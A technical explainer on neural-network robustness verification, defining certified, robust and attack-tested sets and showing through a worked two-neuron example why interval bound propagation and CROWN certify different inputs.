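# Why neural-network verifiers certify different inputs, and what combining their certified sets means

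## What a verifier proves and what a certified set is

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves, whereas ordinary testing only runs the network on examples and counts its mistakes. Researchers have mostly tried to prove that no change to a given picture, up to a given size, alters the label that a classifier gives it. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier or certifier. There are dozens of verifiers, which differ in speed and precision, and two of them often succeed on different pictures even when they are run on the same network and the same test pictures.

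Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that none exist. A proof can, but it requires a precise statement of what to prove, which is awkward to write for neural networks. As Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. We can, however, write down a condition on the input and a condition on the output. For example, if a picture differs from a particular handwritten 7 only by a small change in the brightness of its pixels, the network must still answer 7.

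### Local robustness and the margin

A classifier takes a list of numbers x (for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, the brightness of 784 pixels) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For a test input x₀ with correct label y and a radius ε, the usual set of allowed perturbations is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, which contains every x′ whose coordinates each lie within ε of the corresponding coordinate of x₀. This ball is a cube, because each pixel can change independently by up to ε in either direction. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers mostly use ε = 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on the scale of 256 brightness levels.

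The network is locally robust at x₀ if class y has the highest score for every x′ in the ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use this standard definition in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. "Local" means that the claim covers only the neighbourhood of one input.

A claim about infinitely many pictures becomes a claim about a few numbers once one looks at margins. For each rival class j, the margin at x′ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, f_y(x′) − f_j(x′). Let M_j be the smallest value that this margin takes anywhere in the ball:

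M_j = min over x′ in the ball of [ f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) ]

The network is robust at x₀ exactly when M_j > 0 for every rival j. With ten classes, there are nine minimisation problems per picture.

A verifier can certify an input without computing the exact minima. It computes a lower bound L_j ≤ M_j for each rival and certifies the input if all the L_j are positive. Suppose there are two rivals and the true minima are 0.4 and 1.1, so the network is robust. Lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 are enough to prove this. If the first bound were −0.3 instead, it would still be correct, but the verifier could not certify the input.

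Some verifiers compute only bounds on the minimum because deciding whether it is positive is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for all networks. Approximation is also hard. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius within which a network is robust.

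### Dead, active and unstable neurons

Nonlinearity makes the smallest margin over a cube hard to compute. Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input by weights, adds constants, and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every resulting number z. This replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be one linear formula, and we could compute the smallest margin directly from its coefficients.

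Over a given ball, the number z entering a neuron ranges from l to u. If u ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0 throughout the ball and is dead. If l ≥ 0, it passes z through unchanged and is active (or alive). In both cases it behaves linearly and causes no difficulty. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, because some allowed perturbations switch it on and others switch it off. For example, a neuron with z = 2x − 1 is dead for x between 0.1 and 0.3, active for x between 0.6 and 0.8, and unstable for x between 0.4 and 0.7, where z runs from −0.2 to 0.4. A neuron's state therefore depends on the input and the radius. A verifier usually has only estimates of l and u, and if these are too wide, it has to treat a neuron that never switches as unstable.

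The number of unstable neurons is a better indicator of how difficult a verification problem is than the size of the network. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this on MNIST at ε = 0.1 with an exact method. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. In one, an average of 121 neurons per image were possibly unstable, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. In the other, 546 were possibly unstable, and verification took 136 seconds. A third network had ten times as many ReLUs (48,064), but only 312 were possibly unstable, and verification took 46 seconds.

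### Sound, complete, and out of time

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the network is not robust. Soundness is the whole point of a proof, and the methods in this field are sound on paper, although actual programs sometimes return wrong answers. (Li and colleagues also admit probabilistic verifiers, which may certify wrongly with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.)

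A complete verifier never leaves a robust input uncertified. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) lets a verifier answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and calls it complete if it never answers "unknown" and every "violated" is true. Many tools instead report the result of a search for a counterexample, where "UNSAT" means that the input is robust and "SAT" means that the tool has found an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier computes bounds and certifies the input if they are positive. If they are not, it cannot decide whether the input is robust, so it leaves some robust inputs uncertified however long it runs.

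Complete verifiers get definite answers by splitting into cases. An unstable neuron is either on or off, and once its state is fixed it is linear. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k combinations. Good bounds let the verifier discard most of them in bulk, but the rest can still be far too many to check, so in practice everyone sets a time limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives each query 45 seconds and reports the unfinished ones as unknown. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds. At VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, an instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout, and a tool gets no points for answering "unknown" or running out of time (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

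A complete verifier that runs out of time has, like an incomplete one, settled some inputs and left the rest undecided. Tjeng and colleagues note this, and their experiments include an example. On a small MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them possibly unstable, their complete verifier reached its time limit on 372 test images for which an earlier, incomplete verifier had found certificates. A complete verifier with a time limit may therefore fail to certify inputs that a weaker method certifies. The remaining difference is that more time helps a complete verifier but not an incomplete one that has finished its computation.

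### Robust, certified, and not yet broken

For a given test set, network and radius ε, let R, the robust set, be the test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Let C, a verifier's certified set, be the test inputs that the verifier proves robust with stated settings and a stated time limit. Let A be the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which no attack has succeeded. An attack is a program that searches the ball of radius ε around an input for an adversarial example.

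For a sound verifier, C ⊆ R ⊆ A. The first inclusion restates soundness. The second holds because the ball around an input in R contains no adversarial example for an attack to find, so the input stays in A. This assumes that whenever an attack reports success, the altered input really lies in the ball and the network really misclassifies it. Rounding in computer arithmetic can make this assumption fail. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Since 2026, only a counterexample that satisfies the constraints exactly can refute another tool's proof.

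Dividing the size of each set in the chain by the size of the test set gives certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack. People want to know the robust accuracy, but they can usually measure only the other two. For a few networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test picture is robust, so all three values are known. The table gives their results for four MNIST networks of the same architecture, each trained for the radius at which it was tested. The certificates come from an earlier incomplete verifier by Kolter and Wong, and the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves step by step through the ball in the direction that most increases the network's error.

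| Radius ε | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

At the smallest radius, the verifier and the attack give nearly the same figure. At the largest, the verifier fails to certify more than a quarter of the robust pictures, and the attack misses adversarial examples for nearly a tenth of the test set. The attack's figure is closer to the truth in every row. This fits the decision by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) to report only accuracy under attack in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models. They argue that certificates often underestimate robustness badly. But the attack's error is more harmful because it overstates robustness, so a user who relies on its figure trusts some pictures that an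 adversary can alter to make the network misclassify them.

The gap between A and C can be narrowed from either side. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes AutoAttack, the standard test in RobustBench, which runs four different attacks and counts an input as broken if at least one succeeds, so adding attacks can only shrink A. Better verifiers or longer time limits enlarge C. The inputs in A but not in C are undecided, and on current networks there can be many. Ladner and colleagues list results for six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN, the complete verifier that won the 2026 competition, had 1,000 seconds per picture. On a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it certified 60.28% of the 10,000 test pictures and ran out of time on another 14.33%. The timed-out pictures may or may not be robust, so the robust accuracy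 could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

### What a missing certificate leaves open

"Not certified" and "not robust" are different verdicts. Li and colleagues note that when a verifier fails to certify an input, either the network is not robust there or the verifier is too loose to show that it is. A verifier with a time limit may also have run out of time before completing a proof it could have found. Only a counterexample establishes that an input is not robust. The literature does not always keep this distinction. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) defines the sets correctly and calls a robust input that the verifier misses a false negative, but it also says that such an input "is verified as non-robust", although the verifier has only failed to certify it. Liu and colleagues warn that a solver that over-approximates the network's outputs may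 likewise return "violated" for a property that holds.

The verdicts can differ widely on networks produced by adversarial training, which feeds a network adversarial examples as it learns. According to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, such networks withstand attacks well, but verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time. The slower of the two equal-sized networks above is an example. Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.21% of its test pictures and certified all but 7.21%, which left 3% undecided. They decided every picture for the other network, which was trained with certification in mind, and its error was 4.38%. If every uncertified picture counted as a failure, the first network would look much worse than the second, but it may be slightly better, because its error could be as low as 4.21%.

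Robust accuracy is a property of the network, given the test set and the radius, while certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about verified error, the complement of certified accuracy, which depends on the method of computing bounds as well as on the network. Certified accuracy can therefore fail to show which of two networks is more robust, even when the verifier stays the same. In the results that Ladner and colleagues list, a narrower version of the wide CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, almost six points higher than the wide network's. However, because the verifier timed out on some inputs, the narrower network's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 66.04% and 72.62%. That range lies entirely within the wide network's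 range, so we don't know which network is more robust. Certified accuracy also doesn't show which inputs a verifier certified. Two verifiers that each certify 60% of the test set for the same network may have certified the same images, or may have as little as 20% of the test set in common.

People apply the word "certified" both to a set of test inputs and to a region around one input. The certified set C is a finite list of pictures from the test set. The ball around each of these pictures contains infinitely many others, and the certificate guarantees that the network labels all of them correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the network is robust at all of them, because a ball of the same radius around a picture near the edge extends partly outside the region the proof covers.

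Some methods fix the input and search for the largest ball around it in which the network is robust. The algorithm in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps a lower and an upper limit on this radius and calls a verifier at radii in between, raising the lower limit after a proof and lowering the upper limit after a counterexample. A loose verifier also underestimates the radius. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete methods of the time certified, on average, less than half of the true ℓ∞ radius. At that ratio, an input with a true radius of 0.1 would be certified only to less than 0.05, and a test at ε = 0.1 would leave it out of C.

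## How interval bounds and linear relaxations come to certify different inputs

Nearly every current verifier uses some form of bound propagation, which starts from the range of each input coordinate and computes bounds layer by layer until it has a lower bound on every margin. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, name nine tools that use it, either alone or inside a complete search. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), bounds each neuron from below and above by constants. Linear relaxation, of which CROWN is the main example, uses linear functions of the input instead.

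*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest of the common methods. This is a fair description of typical behaviour, but IBP still certifies some inputs that CROWN does not. Each method discards different information, and which information matters depends on the input. After describing both methods in detail, we show this with a network that has one input and two neurons.

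### Interval bound propagation

IBP describes the range of each neuron by a centre μ and a radius r, so that the neuron's value lies between μ − r and μ + r. At the input, the centre is the test picture x₀ and every radius is ε. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule

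μ_new = Wμ + b

r_new = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value is there because a negative weight flips an interval but does not make it any narrower. Take a neuron that computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 1 and 3. The centres of a and b are 1 and 2, and both radii are 1. The new centre is 2 − 6 = −4 and the new radius is 2 + 3 = 5, so the neuron's value lies between −9 and 1. It reaches −9 when a = 0 and b = 3, and 1 when a = 2 and b = 1.

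ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the endpoints of the input range gives the output range. The range from l to u becomes max(0, l) to max(0, u). In the example, −9 to 1 becomes 0 to 1.

The last layer allows a small improvement. Each of the two scores in a margin is a linear formula in the outputs of the last hidden layer. Gowal and colleagues subtract one formula from the other and then bound the result, instead of bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting. A hidden neuron that contributes equally to both scores therefore cancels out before the bound is computed.

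IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On one MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for IBP and 0.25 seconds for CROWN. This speed is one reason IBP is still used in certified training, which requires computing bounds for every training image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) still base their training objective on it in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

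### What an interval leaves out

IBP computes the exact range of each first-layer neuron, because the pixels in an ℓ∞ ball vary independently and some allowed picture produces each endpoint. It starts to lose precision in the second layer, whose inputs are first-layer neurons that depend on the same pixels and so don't vary independently. IBP keeps only their separate ranges, so it has to allow for every combination of values within them, including combinations that no allowed picture produces.

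Specialists call this the dependency problem. *InTAct* (2025), a paper on continual learning, gives a simple example. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the range [0, 1] from itself and gives [−1, 1]. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that the overestimation also grows with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that the previous layer has already overestimated and widens them further.

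Some of these losses are easy to avoid. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) work through a small network whose two output scores are p + q + 1 and q, where p and q are outputs of ReLUs. Their bounds put the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the margin, which doesn't prove that the first score is always higher. But q cancels when the formulas are subtracted, leaving a margin of p + 1, which is at least 1 because p is never negative. Singh and colleagues use the example to argue for keeping formulas instead of ranges. For this network, though, IBP would also succeed if it merged the last layer with the margin, as Gowal and colleagues do, because q would cancel there too.

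Merging does not help when the quantity that should cancel has already passed through two different ReLUs. The margin then contains the outputs of two neurons, and their ranges don't capture that these outputs move together.

### How CROWN computes a bound

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. This gives a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin throughout the ball, and the smallest value of a linear function over a cube is easy to find.

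CROWN first needs the range l to u of the number entering each ReLU, the pre-activation bounds. For the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic already gives them exactly. For a neuron further in, CROWN runs the whole procedure described below with that neuron in the place of the margin. It therefore has to work from the first layer upwards, and the cost grows with the square of the number of layers. Luna, the tool that LeCates and Wu built, saves some of this work by running IBP first and refining only the ranges of neurons that IBP leaves unstable. (A cheaper variant, CROWN-IBP, takes all the hidden ranges from IBP.)

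Next come the lines. Dead and active neurons are already linear and need no approximation. The graph of an unstable neuron has a bend at zero. Above it, CROWN places the chord that joins the two ends of the graph, and below it a line through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ a·z, for some slope a between 0 and 1

For a neuron whose input z runs from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1, such as 0.5z.

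CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer plus a constant. Where a neuron has a positive weight, CROWN replaces its output by the lower line. Where the weight is negative it uses the upper line, because subtracting too much can only make the total smaller. The result is a linear formula in the inputs of those neurons, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the same replacement works again one layer down. At the end only the pixels remain:

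margin(x) ≥ c·x + d, for every x in the ball

Here c holds one coefficient per pixel and d is a constant. The right-hand side is smallest when every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the final lower bound is

L = c·x₀ + d − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_n|)

CROWN's advantage over IBP comes from the order of these operations. A pixel may affect the margin through hundreds of neurons, and CROWN adds up all of these contributions before taking a minimum, so opposite ones cancel. IBP takes minima and maxima at every layer, so the contributions can no longer cancel when they reach the margin. This advantage disappears where no inputs are shared. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that for a plain sum of independent inputs, symbolic methods such as CROWN fall back to interval arithmetic.

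*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) compares the methods on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output. For inputs x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3, the true output range is −33 to 18.89. IBP gives −56 to 32. CROWN, with a = 0 for every unstable neuron and hidden ranges taken from IBP, gives −42 to 24.3.

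### The lower line

The chord is the closest straight line above an unstable ReLU, but no single line below it is closest for all inputs. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) notes that every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is "tightest" in the sense that no other valid line improves on it everywhere. A steeper line is closer to the ReLU for positive inputs and further from it for negative ones.

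With slope 0, the line is exact for negative inputs, and its error grows to u at the top of the range. With slope 1, it is exact for positive inputs, and its error grows to |l| at the bottom. There it allows outputs as low as l, which is negative, although a ReLU never outputs anything below 0. Singh and colleagues mention this side effect in their own method, which has to record l instead of 0 as the neuron's lowest value to keep its recorded bounds consistent. IBP avoids this by applying the ReLU to both endpoints, so every range it passes on starts at 0 or above.

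The ReLU lies above both 0 and z, but CROWN keeps only one of these lower lines per neuron to limit computation, since substitution then always yields a single formula. Singh and colleagues point out that if p neurons enter a formula with positive weights and each has two lower lines, substituting them produces 2^p different lower bounds, and this happens again at every layer.

So something has to pick the slope. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that this report will call the adaptive slope: a = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and a = 0 otherwise. They chose it to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU. For a slope a, that area is

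(1 − a)·u²/2 + a·l²/2

As a goes from 0 to 1, this area changes linearly from u²/2 to l²/2, so it is always smallest at one of the two ends, and the rule picks that end. Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly system uses the same chord and also chooses between slopes 0 and 1 by area. LeCates and Wu treat the CROWN and DeepPoly analyses as equivalent, but the published rules differ when u = |l|, where CROWN takes slope 1 and DeepPoly takes slope 0.

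There is good evidence that the adaptive slope helps on ordinary networks. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the chord's slope. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 images per network, and the adaptive slope increased the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

But these are averages, and Lyu and colleagues remark that minimising the area guarantees nothing about the final bound. The area measures how far the line is from the ReLU over the neuron's whole range, whereas the bound depends on the one corner of the ball where the linear formula is smallest.

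In the small network of Marzari and colleagues, the adaptive rule would give a worse bound than IBP. One neuron in the first layer has an input between −10 and 18. They gave its lower line slope 0, but the adaptive rule would give it slope 1, because 18 is larger than 10. With slope 0, the lower bound on the output is −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875, whose minimum is −42. If we change only this slope to 1, the bound becomes −10x₁ + 10.125x₂ − 35.875. Its minimum, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, is −66, compared with IBP's −56. At that corner the neuron's input is −10 and its true output is 0, but the line puts the output at −10. The neuron has a weight of 2.75 in the formula, so this error lowers the bound there by 27.5. The bound gets worse even though the adaptive slope reduces the area between the line and the ReLU from 162 to 50.

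### A network with one input

We can now follow both methods on a network small enough to check every number. It has one input x and two classes. The correct class has the score ReLU(x) + 0.4 and the rival has the score ReLU(x − 1), so the margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.4

Neuron A has input x, and neuron B has input x − 1. For x below 0, both are off and the margin is 0.4. Between 0 and 1, only A is on, and the margin rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Beyond 1, both are on, their growth cancels, and the margin stays at 1.4. The margin is never below 0.4, so the network is robust at every input and at any radius. Any failure to certify an input here is therefore due to a limitation of the verifier.

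Let ε = 1. Around a test input x₀, the input of A ranges from x₀ − 1 to x₀ + 1 and the input of B from x₀ − 2 to x₀. Both ranges are exact because there is only one hidden layer. IBP and CROWN therefore start from the same ranges and can differ only in how they treat the ReLUs and the final subtraction.

IBP takes the lowest output of A, subtracts the highest output of B, and adds the constant:

IBP's bound = ReLU(x₀ − 1) − ReLU(x₀) + 0.4

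For x₀ between 0 and 1 this is 0.4 − x₀, and from 1 upwards it is always −0.6.

For CROWN, A has a positive weight in the margin and needs a lower line, while B has a negative weight and needs an upper line. When x₀ lies between 0 and 1, both neurons are unstable. The positive part of A's range is the longer one, so the adaptive slope is 1 and the lower line is simply x. The chord for B works out as (x₀/2)(x − x₀ + 1). Together these give

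m(x) ≥ x − (x₀/2)(x − x₀ + 1) + 0.4

The right-hand side increases with x, so it is smallest at the left end of the ball, x = x₀ − 1. The chord is 0 there, so the minimum is x₀ − 1 + 0.4 = x₀ − 0.6.

For x₀ below 0, B is dead and A is either dead or has slope 0, so CROWN's bound is 0.4. For x₀ between 1 and 2, A is active, and the same formula gives x₀ − 0.6, which is the true minimum in this range. For x₀ of 2 or more, both neurons are active, so CROWN doesn't need to approximate anything.

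| Test input x₀ | True minimum | IBP's bound | CROWN's bound | Certified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | both |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 − x₀ | x₀ − 0.6 | IBP only |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 − x₀ | x₀ − 0.6 | neither |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 − x₀ | x₀ − 0.6 | CROWN only |
| 1 to 2 | x₀ − 0.6 | −0.6 | x₀ − 0.6 | CROWN only |
| above 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 | CROWN only |

Both methods certify inputs below 0, only IBP certifies those from 0 up to 0.4, neither certifies those from 0.4 to 0.6 inclusive, and only CROWN certifies those above 0.6. Inputs 0.4 and 0.6 are uncertified because a bound is exactly 0 there, and a certificate requires a positive bound. At x₀ = 0, A's range is −1 to 1, a tie that the two published rules handle differently. CROWN uses a slope of 1, which gives a bound of −0.6 and no certificate, while DeepPoly uses a slope of 0, which gives a bound of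 0.4 and a certificate.

**At x₀ = 4, only CROWN succeeds.** The input lies between 3 and 5, so A's output lies between 3 and 5 and B's between 2 and 4. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 3 − 4 + 0.4 = −0.6. No input reaches that value, because A outputs 3 only at x = 3 and B outputs 4 only at x = 5. CROWN has the exact formulas x and x − 1 for the two neurons, so it computes x − (x − 1) + 0.4 = 1.4. IBP fails because separate ranges cannot express this cancellation, as in the x − x example. Here, though, each x has passed through its own ReLU, so merging the last layer with the margin does not fix the problem.

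**At x₀ = 0.1, only IBP succeeds.** The input lies between −0.9 and 1.1. A's output is at least 0 and B's is at most 0.1, so IBP's bound is 0 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. IBP again combines outputs that can't occur together, since A outputs 0 only when x ≤ 0 and B outputs 0.1 only when x = 1.1. But B's output is small throughout the ball, so ignoring the dependence lowers the bound by only 0.1.

CROWN gives A the lower line x and B the upper line 0.05(x + 0.9). Its linear bound on the margin is 0.95x + 0.355, which is −0.5 at x = −0.9, where the true margin is 0.4. The whole difference of 0.9 comes from A, which outputs 0 there while its lower line is at −0.9. This time the bound is loose because CROWN chose a bad lower line for A. With slope 0, the margin bound would have been 0.355 − 0.05x, whose minimum is 0.3 at x = 1.1, the same as IBP's.

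The rule goes wrong here because it is based only on one neuron's range, not on how much margin the network has at each end of the ball. It favors slope 1, whose largest error is 0.9, over slope 0, whose largest error is 1.1. But slope 0's error occurs at the right end, where the true margin is 1.4 and exceeds the error, while slope 1's error occurs at the left end, where the margin is only 0.4.

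**At x₀ = 0.5, both fail, for different reasons.** The input lies between −0.5 and 1.5. IBP subtracts B's highest output, 0.5, from A's lowest, 0, and adds the constant 0.4, which gives −0.1. CROWN's linear bound is 0.75x + 0.275, which at x = −0.5 is also −0.1. The two bounds are equal by coincidence. IBP's is 0.5 too low because it ignores the dependence between A and B, and CROWN's is 0.5 too low because it lets A's output go down to −0.5. Changing CROWN's slope for A from 1 to 0 would also give −0.1. Some slopes between 0 and 1 would certify the input, which is why later methods such as α-CROWN search for a good slope instead of fixing it by a rule.

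### What decides the regions

For x₀ between 0 and 1, IBP's bound falls short of the true minimum by x₀, a loss that grows because B's highest output grows as the ball moves to the right. CROWN's loss is 1 − x₀, which shrinks because the negative part of A's range shrinks. A method certifies the input when its loss is smaller than the true minimum of 0.4. The two losses add up to 1, so they cannot both be below 0.4, and for x₀ from 0.4 to 0.6 neither is. If the constant in the margin were 0.6 instead of 0.4, both methods would certify the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6.

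Which inputs each method certifies also depends on the radius ε. For ε below 0.4, both methods certify every input of this network. At ε = 0.5, IBP still certifies every input, but CROWN misses those from 0 to 0.1, so IBP does strictly better even though it is supposedly the looser method. Each method certifies inputs that the other misses only when ε is from 0.7 to just below 1.4. When ε is 1.4 or more, IBP fails at every input x₀ ≥ 0, and the two bounds are equal below 0, so CROWN certifies everything that IBP certifies and more. CROWN starts to fail at a smaller radius than IBP because its loss, though never more than ε, is largest around x₀ = 0, where the true minimum is only 0.4. IBP's loss can reach 2ε, but only on the right, where the true minimum is 1.4.

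Even Fast-Lin, an older linear relaxation, can certify an input in the gap. It gives A the lower slope (x₀ + 1)/2 when A is unstable. At x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 1, its bound is 0.025, which is just enough to certify the input, while IBP and CROWN with the adaptive slope both fail. At x₀ = −0.2, both of them reach the exact minimum of 0.4, but Fast-Lin's bound is −0.08, so it fails to certify the input. Fast-Lin and CROWN are therefore incomparable, meaning that each certifies some input the other does not, even though they differ only in the slope of one line.

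Two verifiers can have the same certified accuracy even when they certify different inputs. On a test set of −1, 0.1, 0.5 and 4, again with ε = 1, IBP and CROWN would both have a certified accuracy of 50%, but −1 is the only input that both would certify.

A two-neuron network proves that such disagreements are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common. Lyu and colleagues show that with suitable lines CROWN's bounds are never looser than IBP's, so whenever only IBP certifies an input, the cause is CROWN's choice of lines. The default choice can do badly on real networks too. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with IBP and tested it at ε = 0.3. IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test pictures, and CROWN failed on 65.26%. IBP therefore certified at least 54% of the test set that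 CROWN could not, though we can't tell from these totals whether CROWN also certified pictures that IBP missed.

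## When one verifier's certified set contains another's

On the one-variable network, IBP and CROWN with the adaptive slope are incomparable. For other pairs of verifiers, one certifies everything the other does, whatever the network. The usual way to prove this is through the bounds. Verifier V dominates verifier W if V's lower bound on the margin is at least as high as W's for every network, input, radius and rival class. Whenever W's bounds are all positive, V's are too, so W's certified set lies inside V's on any test set. Running W as well as V may then save time but cannot add a certificate. (This assumes that both run to the end.)

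Over all networks, containment is equivalent to dominance, even though containment depends only on the signs of the bounds. Suppose that on some two-class network W's bound is 0.3 and V's is 0.1. If the correct class's score is lowered by 0.2 everywhere, the bounds become 0.1 and −0.1, because all the verifiers in this section handle an added constant without error. W then certifies the input and V does not. So a single network on which W's bound is higher shows that V neither dominates W nor certifies everything W does, and one example in each direction makes a pair incomparable.

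### Dominance and average tightness

Papers often call one method "tighter" than another to mean that it usually gives better bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) call one relaxation "strictly tighter" than another only if it provably certifies every input the other does, and they note that such proofs exist for only a few pairs.

One of these pairs is hBox and IBP. hBox gives an unstable neuron the same constant limits as IBP, from 0 to u. But when a neuron is active, hBox keeps the formula "output = input", whereas IBP keeps only the range. The formula implies the range, so hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies. On the one-variable network with ε = 1, hBox also certifies every input from 2 upwards, where both neurons are active.

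For the other pairs, Jovanović and colleagues measure average tightness. They try to certify a test set at 100 radii, plot the share of inputs certified against the radius, and take the area under the curve. CROWN had a larger area than DeepZ on all eight trained networks they measured (3.36 against 3.00 on the first, for example). But CROWN does not dominate DeepZ, because they treat DeepZ as equivalent to Fast-Lin, which certifies x₀ = 0.5 on the one-variable network when CROWN fails.

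An average can still rule out dominance. On a normally trained MNIST network, CROWN-IBP had a larger area than hBox, 2.15 against 1.76. On a network of the same architecture trained with adversarial examples, hBox had the larger area, 4.76 against 4.20. If one method dominated the other, its area would be at least as large on every network, so the two are incomparable. Jovanović and colleagues say that their conclusions are consistent across all experiments, but the ranking of these two methods is an exception.

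### When linear relaxations contain IBP

Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN with suitable lines dominates IBP. They start by observing that IBP is a special case of CROWN. If CROWN encloses each ReLU between two horizontal lines, at heights ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), substituting these lines immediately replaces every neuron with a number, which is IBP's calculation.

Lyu and colleagues then use a result from the earlier paper *Fastened CROWN*: if one pair of lines lies between another pair over the neuron's whole range, the inner pair gives a bound at least as tight. They therefore need lines that stay between IBP's two constants. For dead and active neurons, the exact formulas 0 and z stay between them. For an unstable neuron, they take the chord as the upper line, which never rises above u, and 0 as the lower line, which is the same as IBP's. They call this the tight strategy. By their Theorem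 2, CROWN with these lines is never looser than IBP.

The adaptive slope violates the premise about the lower line. When the rule picks slope 1, CROWN's lower line is below IBP's constant for negative z and above it for positive z, so neither is tighter over the whole range. Any other positive slope has the same problem to a smaller degree, since a line of slope a falls to a·l at z = l. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that CROWN certifies every input IBP certifies, and at x₀ = 0.1 CROWN fails where IBP succeeds.

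Now give every unstable neuron in the one-variable network the lower slope 0, again with ε = 1. For x₀ between 0 and 1, neuron A contributes nothing to the lower bound and neuron B keeps its chord, so

m(x) ≥ 0.4 − (x₀/2)(x − x₀ + 1)

This is smallest at the right end of the ball, x = x₀ + 1, where it equals 0.4 − x₀, the same as IBP's bound. For x₀ ≥ 1, A is active and the slope rule no longer affects the result. At x₀ = 1.5 the bound is 0.9, and at x₀ = 4 it is 1.4, while IBP's bound is −0.6 at both. So the method certifies every input that IBP certifies, plus every input from 1 upwards.

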